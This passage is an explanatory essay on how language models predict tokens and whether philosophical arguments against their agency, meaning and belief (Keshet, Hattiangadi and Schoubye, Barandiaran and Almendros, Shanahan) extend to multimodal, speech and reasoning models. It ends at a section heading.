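# Do arguments about next-token prediction apply to multimodal, speech and reasoning models?

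## How does a language model predict the next token, and what counts as agency?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each item in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. To write a reply, the software draws one item according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network on a very large collection of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

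Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such a system can be an agent, meaning something that acts rather than something in which events merely happen. Some argue that it can't, because a machine that only predicts and samples does not choose anything. Keshet (2026) defends an argument of this type in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* and extends it from text-only chatbots to vision-language, speech-language and reasoning models. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, and sometimes images. A speech-language model takes in speech, produces it, or both, without relying wholly on a written transcript. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning (training on its own outputs, with rewards for the good ones).

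Leading models of 2026 often belong to all three kinds, and the term "LLM" has broadened accordingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any large transformer-based model that processes language, code, images or tool commands. Whether Keshet's extension works depends on which features of a text-only model the argument relies on and what sort of agency it denies.

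### From text to a probability for every token

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that tokens are a compromise between whole words and single letters. A vocabulary of whole words becomes impractically large and fails on any word missing from the training text, while single letters make every sequence very long. Byte pair encoding, a widely used method, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches its target size. It might split "highest" into "high" and "est". Developers can also turn patches of an image or slices of sound into tokens.

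*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model whose design later models largely kept, processes text. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it splits "Elephants don't play" into five: "Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play". The network replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers, called its embedding. Training arranges these lists so that related tokens lie near each other. For example, "cat" and "tiger" are close in many dimensions but further apart in those that a person might interpret as size or habitat. The network also adds a signal for each token's position, because word order affects meaning: "John Searle invented the Chinese Room" is a different claim from "The Chinese Room invented John Searle".

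The lists then pass through 96 blocks of processing in sequence. Each block begins with attention, which distinguishes the transformer from earlier networks. For every position, attention computes how relevant each earlier position is and mixes in information in that proportion, so a verb's position can receive information about its subject from far back in the sentence. GPT-3 runs 96 of these attention operations in parallel in each block. A feed-forward network then transforms the result, and these networks together hold most of the model's parameters. After the last block, the model converts the list at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

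A language model has to compute probabilities for continuations that never appeared in its training data, so it can't just look up how often each word followed the last few. With 50,257 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, roughly a trillion times the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training data. Nearly every long input is therefore new. For this reason, Barandiaran and Almendros accept "statistical" as a correct but incomplete description. They add that nobody can say in human terms what most of the network's intermediate operations correspond to.

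### The training objective

A language model in the mathematical sense assigns a probability to a whole text. The chain rule of probability splits that number into next-token probabilities:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

The upright bar means "given". If the three factors are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the sentence has probability 0.0001. The rule is exact, and any probability distribution over texts can be written this way, however much long-range structure it has. Predicting only the next token therefore does not limit what the distribution can capture. The limits come from the size of the network, the data, and the number of earlier tokens that the model can take into account (2,048 in GPT-3, far more in current models).

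The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows that, for next-token prediction, this loss reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. If the training text continues with "all" and the model assigned "all" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 nats for a probability of 0.01. The loss at that position does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other tokens.

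Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses on individual tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the chain rule gives the whole text. In the cat example, the three losses are 3.00, 4.61 and 1.61 nats, and their total, 9.21, is the negative logarithm of 0.0001. Lowering the average loss per token is therefore the same as raising the probability of the training text as a whole. An algorithm calculates which small change to each weight in the network would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection of text.

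Keshet correctly points out that this objective contains no term for truth or meaning. Jurafsky and Martin focus on what a network has to learn to score well. Having learned some arithmetic helps it predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and having learned the name Virginia Woolf helps it complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". Describing the objective therefore doesn't describe what the trained network contains.

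During this stage, the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens and not from its own output, a method called teacher forcing. Take the text "So long and thanks for all the fish". After "for", the model may give its highest probability to "your". The algorithm records the loss on "all", discards the model's guess, and has the model predict the next token from "So long and thanks for all". In use, the model continues from tokens it has produced, so an early error stays in the text on which every later prediction depends.

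### Sampling

The network outputs a list of probabilities. A separate step, called decoding, then picks a token, and chance enters at this step. Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is cold and", the vocabulary has only three tokens, and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. Developers can make the probabilities less or more even by first dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0.

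| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| grey | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| windy | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature raises the odds of "overcast" against "grey" from 2.7:1 to 7.4:1. In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token is always chosen. This is called greedy decoding, and it is deterministic, so the same model produces the same text from the same input. Developers mostly avoid it for conversation because, as Jurafsky and Martin report, it produces generic and repetitive text. With plain sampling at temperature 1, each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that one is chosen often enough to spoil a sentence. Other common settings therefore sample only from the most probable tokens.

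The chance element comes from a random-number generator outside the network, which starts from a number called a seed. Raschka (2026), in *From Conventional LLMs to Reasoning Models to Agents*, illustrates this with the weather sentence: with seed 42 the program always selects "overcast", and with seed 99 it always selects "grey". The network computes the same probabilities whichever seed is used. Some developers set the seed from a secret key so that they can later recognise text from their own model, and this doesn't change the probabilities either. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution that a model has learned from any particular sample. Blandness in a chatbot's answers, for instance, may come from a low temperature and a cautious system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and tells us little about the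 distribution.

### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on example requests with good responses, still with the cross-entropy loss. In preference training, people then judge which of two answers is better, and the model is trained, often by reinforcement learning, to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. For reasoning models, Raschka describes a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lin cautions that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter over an unchanged predictor.

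### Seven features

Arguments against the agency of language models draw on some or all of the following features. They describe a text-only model after pre-training.

1. The network is a transformer.
2. Its training objective is to predict the next token.
3. Its training data are texts that people wrote.
4. It takes in and emits discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary.
5. Sampling takes place only when the model generates text, and plays no part in training.
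6. Text is its only input.
7. Its weights stay fixed in use.

Keshet relies on the first six. Barandiaran and Almendros focus more on the fixed weights, stressing that a conversation does not change the network. All continuity comes from the growing text, which the software feeds back in at each step. They compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A product can store notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, but this changes the input, not the weights.

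A model can have some of these features without the others. An LSTM, an older kind of network, can predict the next token without being a transformer. BERT, a Google model from 2018, is a transformer, but it fills in hidden words from the context on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Greedy decoding removes sampling and leaves the other features unchanged. Reinforcement learning removes the fifth feature even in a text-only chatbot, since it generates training data from the model's own output as training proceeds. An argument may therefore fail for a model that lacks a feature the argument relies on, but still apply to a model that lacks a different one. Keshet relies little on the transformer architecture. He says that his arguments cover systems that learn by next-token prediction and produce output by sampling.

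### Three senses of agency

"Agent" is at least as slippery as "language model". Much of the disagreement comes from people who use the word for different things.

Goal-directed agency is the capacity to act so as to bring about an outcome, and to adjust when circumstances change. A chess program has this capacity within the game. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another way to pursue a win. Engineers usually mean something close to this by agency. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, describe agents as performing actions, observing the effects and using that feedback to adapt how they act. Agency also comes in degrees. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) contrasts programs that pursue a goal well in one narrow setting, such as chess or Go, with language models, which cope with many settings but may change their behaviour because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt.

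Intentional agency further requires that the agent act because of its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Ward describes this as a common view of agency in philosophy. For example, a person's belief that it will rain and her desire to stay dry cause her to take an umbrella, and a different belief would have led her to act differently. Whether a machine can meet this condition depends heavily on what a belief is. Some philosophers hold that believing something means being disposed to act in certain ways, and others that it means having the right internal representation. Daniel Dennett proposed a third approach, the intentional stance, on which we may ascribe beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps us explain and predict its behaviour.

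Ward adopts Dennett's approach, which makes the two senses nearly the same. He treats "it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals" and "the system adapts robustly, across many environments, to achieve coherent goals" as essentially equivalent. Anyone who thinks that beliefs must be more than a useful description will still distinguish the two senses, and may accept that a chess program pursues a win but deny that it wants to win.

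Commitment-bearing agency is Keshet's own term for the capacity to take one's actions as one's own and to answer for them. For example, a person who intends to keep a promise understands herself as bound to a future action. She can later recognise that she has kept or broken the promise, and can stand by the commitment or disown it. He contrasts deliberate deception, for which we blame people, with harm done during an epileptic seizure, for which we normally don't. On his account, this kind of agency requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's states are about things for the agent itself and not only under other people's interpretation. The agent must also be able to attribute its actions to itself. Its actions don't have to be unpredictable, because he takes free will to consist in acting for reasons and owning what one does.

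On most views, a dog that scratches at the door because it wants to go out is an agent in the intentional sense, though nobody would hold it to a promise. A real animal can therefore have one kind of agency without another, and the different kinds raise different worries. Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he thinks requires commitment-bearing agency. Ward notes that arguments that AI is dangerous often rely on goal-directedness instead. Even if Keshet is right that a language model can't make a promise, it could still pursue an outcome that nobody wanted.

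A claim about agency can be about either the model alone or the larger system that contains it. Developers commonly wrap a model in a program that carries out some of the model's outputs as actions, such as a web search or a computer command, and adds the results to the next input. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program a harness. Lin observes that the resulting loop can function as a controller that makes decisions, even though every call to the model is still a next-token prediction. An argument that the network alone is not an agent therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the loop isn't one.

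## What do arguments from next-token prediction say about agency?

Arguments that start from how a language model works reach different conclusions: that the model can't be morally responsible, that its words mean nothing, that it has no goals of its own, or only that people should be careful about saying it believes things. Giving a model a camera, a voice or a chain of thought may remove the support for one of these conclusions without affecting the others.

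### Keshet: sampling is not choosing

In outline, Keshet argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires free will.
2. The free will that matters for responsibility is commitment-bearing agency.
3. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality (states that are about things for the agent itself) and self-attributed action (acts that the agent takes to be its own).
4. Language models have neither.
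5. So language models are not morally responsible for what they produce.

Keshet's argument is short. PhilML's web page, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, lists the paper on the programme of a July 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The workshop limits submissions to four pages before references and appendix, and Keshet answers objections in the appendix.

Steps 1 to 3 are about responsibility in general, for people and dogs as much as for chatbots. Whether they are true doesn't depend on any of the seven features of a text-only model. How a model is built matters only to the claim that language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.

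Keshet's main reason for that claim is that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, learned from data, fully describes what a language model does. He draws on the training objective, the human-written data and the vocabulary of tokens. If that description is complete, nothing the model does amounts to recognising a reason or standing by a claim. The model's sentences seem to be about things, but he regards this intentionality as derived. On this view, "Paris is the capital of France" is about Paris because of the people who wrote the training texts and those who read the output.

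Keshet illustrates the lack of ownership with promises. A model may output the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another. A person who did this could notice the conflict and give up one of the two positions. He holds that the model can't reconcile the two outputs or treat either as binding.

Sampling lets a model give different replies to the same question, but Keshet denies that this variability amounts to choice or authorship. Raschka's weather example shows why someone might agree. A new seed changed the word but not the network's probabilities, so the difference can't be explained by a reason that the network had. Switching to greedy decoding wouldn't answer Keshet's objection, because he accepts determinism and objects that the model doesn't own the result.

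Because Keshet extends the argument to vision-language, speech-language and reasoning models, text-only input can't be essential to his case, even though it belongs to his description of a standard language model. Other things do have to be true for the extension to work:

- In a vision-language model, a picture must do no more than change the input from which the network computes its probabilities. If seeing pictures gave the model states that are about things for the model itself, one half of step 4 would be false.
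- In a speech-language model that produces sound, the sounds must come from the same sort of learned mapping as written words do.
- In a reasoning model, training with rewards must leave the description of a mapping learned from data essentially intact, and the chain of thought must be more sampled text, with no weighing of reasons in it.

Keshet nearly states the condition on reasoning models when he discusses moral argument. He argues that when language models write sophisticated arguments about ethical dilemmas, they reproduce learned linguistic patterns and take no stance toward what they generate. In his view, these arguments don't show that the models reason as moral agents do, because simulating reasoning doesn't produce commitment.

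Keshet's other replies concern the theory of mind behind the argument. He accepts that Dennett's intentional stance is useful but denies that it settles anything about responsibility. He argues that ascribing beliefs to a system in this way shows how people predict its behavior, but leaves open whether its states mean anything to it. Ward and Keshet disagree on this point.

Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance, whether neurons or silicon chips implement it. A machine with the right organisation would therefore have the mental state. Keshet replies that matching a person's input-output behaviour doesn't show that the machine's states are meaningful for it, or that it owns its outputs as commitments. He says even a complex functional structure isn't enough without both.

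Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Keshet discusses a version from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which an act is free if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet is sympathetic to this view, but thinks that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a language model's behaviour, so the model fails even the compatibilist's test.

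### Hattiangadi and Schoubye: beliefs about tokens at most

If a model's intentionality is only derived, it is natural to ask what its words mean. Strictly speaking, nothing, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument, slightly expanded, is this:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions to communicate and suitable beliefs about what the words mean.
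2. A language model has at most beliefs about the statistics of tokens and an intention to predict tokens.
3. Beliefs and intentions about tokens are not suitable ones.
4. So a language model's outputs have no literal meaning.

The argument for the claim about meaning starts with an ambiguous word. Suppose Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. That would mean her intention helped determine what she said, even though a more natural interpretation was available to her listeners.

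They argue more generally that sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and that endlessly many conventions could govern them, so a speaker has to adopt one set. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can be the storage space of a car in Britain. A speaker can't intend just any meaning, though. Sita can't tell a group of Canadians in Toronto that there is something in the boot and mean the car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her that way.

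Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes of speakers, since small children talk well without any idea of a convention. Sita's implicit beliefs about her words consist of a set of concepts that correspond to the words and model what they contribute to the truth of a sentence. She has one concept for the mammal and another for the piece of equipment. She has an implicit intention when a thought containing one of those concepts explains what she says. Whether a language model has anything comparable depends on its internal workings.

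Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that it doesn't, and they begin with tokens. Byte pair encoding merges characters by frequency, so a vocabulary built from English will include "ee" and "ea" whether or not these strings mean anything. The word "bat" gets the same code whether the writer means the animal or the club, though attention then alters the numbers at that position to fit the context. More generally, the network operates only on codes. Developers have trained networks of the same kind on images, brain scans and protein structures, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a transformer can't distinguish codes for English text from codes for amino acids, someone's browser history or the brain activity of a fish. The argument extends easily to multimodal models. If it is correct, feeding in pictures only gives the network more numbers whose source it can't identify.

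They also argue from how models are trained. Pre-training adjusts the model only to predict tokens, and they say that fine-tuning works in much the same way on more specialised data, even when people judge the answers. A model trained to answer questions has learned which sequences tend to follow which others, but not that some of them are questions. So they limit its possible beliefs to correlations between tokens, and its possible intentions to predicting the missing token. The argument therefore requires next-token prediction to describe post-training as well as pre-training, so reinforcement learning in reasoning models is an important case for it.

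Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how a person and a model answer a question. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands the names, recalls that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops at West 4th Street and that this station is near the university, and says so because she wants to answer sincerely. They argue that a model given the same question has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only information about which codes occur together.

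Sita may choose among several wordings, but they all express the same belief. A model sampling at any temperature above zero chooses among tokens that need not share a meaning, and each token it picks early on constrains all the later ones. The model may therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

One objection to the argument is that a model borrows its meanings from the people who wrote its training text, just as a student who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, reply that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

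They add a thought experiment in which the training text came from speakers of English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and all the statistics of the text stayed the same. The model would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same outputs, so its outputs can't depend on what the words mean. The example fits a text-only model best. The statistics would be harder to hold fixed with captioned pictures, because people who used "bat" to mean a plate would presumably write it under pictures of plates.

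Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that chatbots seem to make sense because readers supply the meaning themselves. They call this "ersatz meaning". If an ant crawling over sand happened to trace the sentence about the bat, a passer-by would read it automatically, but would agree on reflection that the ant had said nothing. They think ersatz meaning can still be useful. People who ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly do well to read "bat" in the answer as the animal, and they may learn something true.

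The argument has indirect consequences for agency. If it is right, a model has no communicative intentions, which belong to intentional agency. The argument also bears on commitment-bearing agency, since a string with no meaning can hardly be a promise. It does not challenge goal-directed agency, and even includes the concession, for the sake of argument, that a model might intend to predict tokens.

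### Barandiaran and Almendros: no norms of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models count as agents fairly easily under one influential theory of the mind, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, a language model can infer from a forecast of rain that an umbrella would help, and it could tell somebody to bring one.

They find this too liberal and turn to embodied and enactive theories, which explain minds through the activity of a living body in its surroundings. Their argument has this form:

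1. An autonomous agent produces or at least sustains itself as a distinct individual (individuality), has norms that arise from doing so (normativity), and regulates its dealings with its surroundings by those norms, so that it is their source (interactional asymmetry).
2. A language model neither produces nor sustains itself.
3. Its norms come from outside.
4. It is at most partly the source of its interactions.
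5. So a language model is not an autonomous agent.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and this process makes some chemicals good for it and others poisonous. The bacterium changes how it moves to reach the good ones. Human agency has further layers, including a network of habits that sustains a person's identity and gives her goals beyond survival. The last condition excludes cases in which someone benefits without acting, such as when a nurse turns a patient in bed.

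Language models fail the individuality condition because people build, run and repair them. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the individual would be. The candidates are the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Fixed weights strengthen the case against individuality, since using a model doesn't change it, whereas a bacterium or a person continually remakes itself by acting.

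On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that engineers choose the loss function and that nothing is at stake for the model when its predictions are poor, since it doesn't decay or starve. They add that models can often find mistakes in their earlier answers when a user asks, but don't notice them unprompted. This argument depends little on next-token prediction, because any external objective would support the same conclusion. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves list reinforcement alongside loss functions as an external source of norms.

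Barandiaran and Almendros are less certain about the last condition. A prompt sets the model going, and it then rolls "downhill" towards the next token. But every token it emits becomes part of the input, so the model partly reshapes the slope. Programs that add memory, planning and tools increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such systems partly escape being merely reactive, but still deny them agency because the systems lack individuality and norms of their own.

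A similar conclusion applies to reasoning models. Training on purposeful human texts gives any language model's output the structure of purposeful action, and training on chains of thought extends this structure to whole procedures. But the model has no concern for whether it reaches the goal. In a note, Barandiaran and Almendros describe the intentionality of these systems as derived twice over. The model takes it from the training data, then generates text with the same structure, which shapes its later output.

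Barandiaran and Almendros explain that image and audio tokens share one space with text tokens, and conclude that "the architecture remains fundamentally the same." This describes a model's inputs better than its outputs. They add in a note that systems for generating images, sound and video typically use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. They also mention models that control robots, which they think bring AI much closer to embodied accounts of the mind, but they consider it too early to judge the results.

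Autonomous agency in their sense doesn't correspond exactly to goal-directed, intentional or commitment-bearing agency. It resembles goal-directed agency, but the goals must also arise from the agent's own existence. A bacterium has autonomous agency even though it can't promise anything. A chess program pursues a win, but it doesn't qualify because that goal came from the programmer. Not all sceptics require goals to arise in this way. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) deliberately avoid making life or consciousness a condition. They ask whether a system's own accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment shape its actions and goals. They conclude that the language models of the time were not agents yet, and suggest combining existing designs to build one.

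### Shanahan: when to speak of belief

The most cautious of these arguments concerns the use of words such as "knows" and "believes". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model from the product built around it, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A system has beliefs in the full sense only if it can tell truth from falsehood, which requires updating what it holds in the light of evidence from a shared world.
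2. A bare language model only computes which words are likely to follow, and has no access to anything against which to check them.
3. A simple chatbot adds software for taking turns and a prompt that makes the text look like a dialogue, and neither supplies that access.
4. So neither the bare model nor the simple chatbot has beliefs in the full sense.

Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it will probably continue with "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the world and the second is about a novel, but Shanahan says that the model does the same thing in both cases, which is to generate likely words. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. He compares the former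 to knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", which isn't knowledge of any fact about stars.

Shanahan also denies that a simple chatbot has communicative intent. When Bob tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he knows that a person asked, has some idea what she wants to find out, and expects his reply to affect what she believes. In Shanahan's view, the chatbot doesn't know that anyone is talking to it.

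Shanahan doubts that an image supplied by the user provides the missing reality for most vision-language models of the time, because their weights were frozen after they had learned which words go with which images. He calls this relation between word and picture mere correlation, whereas the relation between people's words and their shared world is causal. A model that outputs "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to a kennel, because kennels often appear in pictures of dogs. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about an image, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and then adjusted its weights to stop making the false ones.

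SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to score how useful each of the robot's possible actions would be for carrying out a spoken or written request, such as clearing up a spillage. A separate perception module estimated which actions were feasible, for instance whether there was a sponge within reach, and the system combined the two scores. Shanahan grants that the words in such a system may be grounded, because they mediate between perception and action. But he advises the same caution as for a chatbot, because the language model had learned from text alone, without talking to anyone in a shared world, and the robot did very little with language.

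In "Talking About Large Language Models", Murray Shanahan finds reasoning a harder case. Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on what its sentences are about: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. A model's lack of contact with the world is therefore no objection to saying that it reasons. Shanahan worries instead about whether its reasoning is reliable. Programmers build a theorem prover to follow the rules of logic, while a model that writes out its steps is completing a pattern, and nothing guarantees that the pattern preserves truth. He was writing about models that users prompted to reason step by step, before developers began training them to do so with reinforcement learning.

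He did discuss reinforcement learning from human preferences, but thought it changed little. He suggested that a model trained this way is equivalent to a raw model whose training data included many extra texts of the kind that raters like. Conversely, with an astronomical number of raters and enough time, one could in principle produce an ordinary language model from random output using rewards alone. In his view, the finished model matters more than the process that made it. This implies that training a reasoning model with rewards doesn't by itself put it beyond his argument.

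In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' conclusion that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and could never have beliefs, and he regrets some of his earlier wording. He says he was asking when it is appropriate to use a word and was not making a metaphysical claim. He explains that "belief" is most naturally used when a creature goes and finds something out. For example, someone points at a pot across the room and asks whether it is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in and reports back.

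Shanahan orders systems from the bare model, through the simple chatbot, models that take in images, and models that can fetch web pages or run code, to models that control a robot or an avatar. In this ordering, each step reduces the need for caution about saying a system has "beliefs". Keshet treats vision-language models as further instances of the same case, whereas Shanahan treats them as already different to some degree.

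### Which features each argument needs

In the table below, "needed" means that the argument loses a premise if a model lacks the feature, and "helps" means that it loses one of several supporting reasons. For example, a model that generates pictures by diffusion does not predict a next token, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to restate their claim about training, while Barandiaran and Almendros could keep their claim about external norms unchanged.

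| Feature | Keshet | Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Barandiaran and Almendros | Shanahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transformer | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2. Next-token objective | Needed | Needed, in post-training too | Not needed; any external objective will do | Needed, as a description of what the finished model does |
| 3. Human-written training data | Helps | Not needed | Helps | Helps |
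| 4. Discrete tokens | Helps | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| 5. Sampling only in use | Helps | Helps | Not needed | Not needed |
| 6. Text-only input | Not needed | Helps | Not needed | Helps |
| 7. Fixed weights | Not needed | Not needed | Helps | Helps |
| Kind of agency at issue | Commitment-bearing | Intentional | Goal-directed, with goals of the agent's own | Intentional |
| What must be true of a new kind of model | A learned mapping accounts for all it does, its states mean nothing to it, and it doesn't own its outputs | Its training never goes beyond predicting codes, and it has no concepts that track what the codes stand for | Its goals come from outside, and it does nothing to sustain itself | It can't check its words against a shared world and change in response |

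## Do these arguments succeed against text-only models?

If an argument fails against a text-only chatbot, there is nothing to extend to a multimodal or speech model. The philosophers in the previous section argue with care, but several of them rely at some point on short inferences that people also use to dismiss chatbots as "just next-token predictors". One is that predicting tokens is all a model does, because developers train it to do that. Another is that a model has no beliefs or reasons, because arithmetic completely explains its output. A third is that it can't plan, because it writes one token at a time. A fourth is that it doesn't choose anything, because a random draw picks each token.

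### From the training objective to what a model does

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's pre-training objective that it only predicts tokens. They argue that this inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make the point about post-training with two household products. They start from the view that a thing's function is what people designed it to do, and add that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play with new colours and moulds, so its function is now to be a toy. The makers of WD-40 developed it to displace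 water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company ever reformulated the basic product for that purpose, so its function is still to displace water.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if training is a reason to call a language model a token predictor, it is also a reason to call a chatbot a question answerer. People call a language model a token predictor, rather than a mere number cruncher, because its developers adjusted its numbers until it predicted tokens well. The developers then adjusted the numbers again until it answered questions and gave advice well.

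The WD-40 example also limits what this shows. On this account, using something in a new way does not by itself change its function, so a base model prompted to answer questions remains a next-token predictor unless further training makes it something else.

A sceptic's best reply is to accept the new function and deny that it matters. Play-Doh's function as a toy comes from its makers' purposes, not from any interest of its own in play. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a chatbot's norms come from outside in much the same way. Keshet can also accept that a chatbot answers questions but deny that it stands by the answers.

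Post-training is a bigger problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because they infer what a model could believe or intend from what its training optimises. If post-training optimises for answers that people find accurate and helpful, "predict the missing token" no longer describes all of the training. Adopting Shanahan's view that the finished model matters more than the process that made it would not help them, because the pre-training objective would then matter less too, and their inference depends on that objective.

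Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that "next-token predictor" explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is good at identifying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. They compare the "just next token" view to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection. Copying genes is essential to evolution, but biologists also need to study whole organisms, because how organisms interact with the world determines which genes get copied. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but what it has learned about relations among tokens explains why the paragraph answers the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept all of this, since they say a model learns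 just these relations. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that sceptics make the other mistake, which is to confuse levels of explanation. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and gave them brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting the next sensory input and correcting their errors. That learning produced knowledge and skills, which run on neurons. A person doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction or sensory prediction, even though both help explain why she can add.

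Alexander finds the same levels in AI. A company designs the system, next-token prediction shapes it, and the trained network does what that shaping produced. He says that calling a language model a next-token predictor describes it at the same level as calling a person a predictor of sense data. At the level where a person is doing arithmetic, the model may be doing arithmetic too.

In one of his examples, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, studied how Claude predicts when the next token will be a line break. They found that the network represents the number of characters already in the line as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. It then compares this with the expected length of the line by an operation that amounts to rotating such curves. Nobody specified this method, and it is nothing like a table of which token usually follows which.

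In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe what happens when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Inside the network, the model first gets from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. They also point out that simple objectives can produce complicated subsidiary ones. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals defend territories and form social bonds.

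Millière and Buckner discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board state from the network's internal activity. When they flipped a square in that internal record, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. So the network's predictions depended on something it had learned about the game beyond which move names tend to follow which. Later work suggests that it tracked the board with a large collection of local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure.

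Sceptics can object that predictive coding is a theory about the brain, not an established fact, and Alexander himself calls the parallel close but not exact. He doesn't need it, though, because the comparison with evolution already shows that an objective and its product can be very different. A better reply is that the comparison shows only that we can't infer from a simple objective that a model doesn't think. Selection for reproduction produced tapeworms as well as mathematicians, so the comparison doesn't establish that a simple objective led to thought in a language model.

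That reply is sound, but it shifts the question from training to trained networks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept in principle that a model's internal workings decide whether it has anything like a speaker's concepts, so they can't use the training objective to establish that it has beliefs only about tokens. They have to show that states like Othello-GPT's record of the board are about tokens rather than a board, which is a question about grounding.

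### From a complete explanation to no mind

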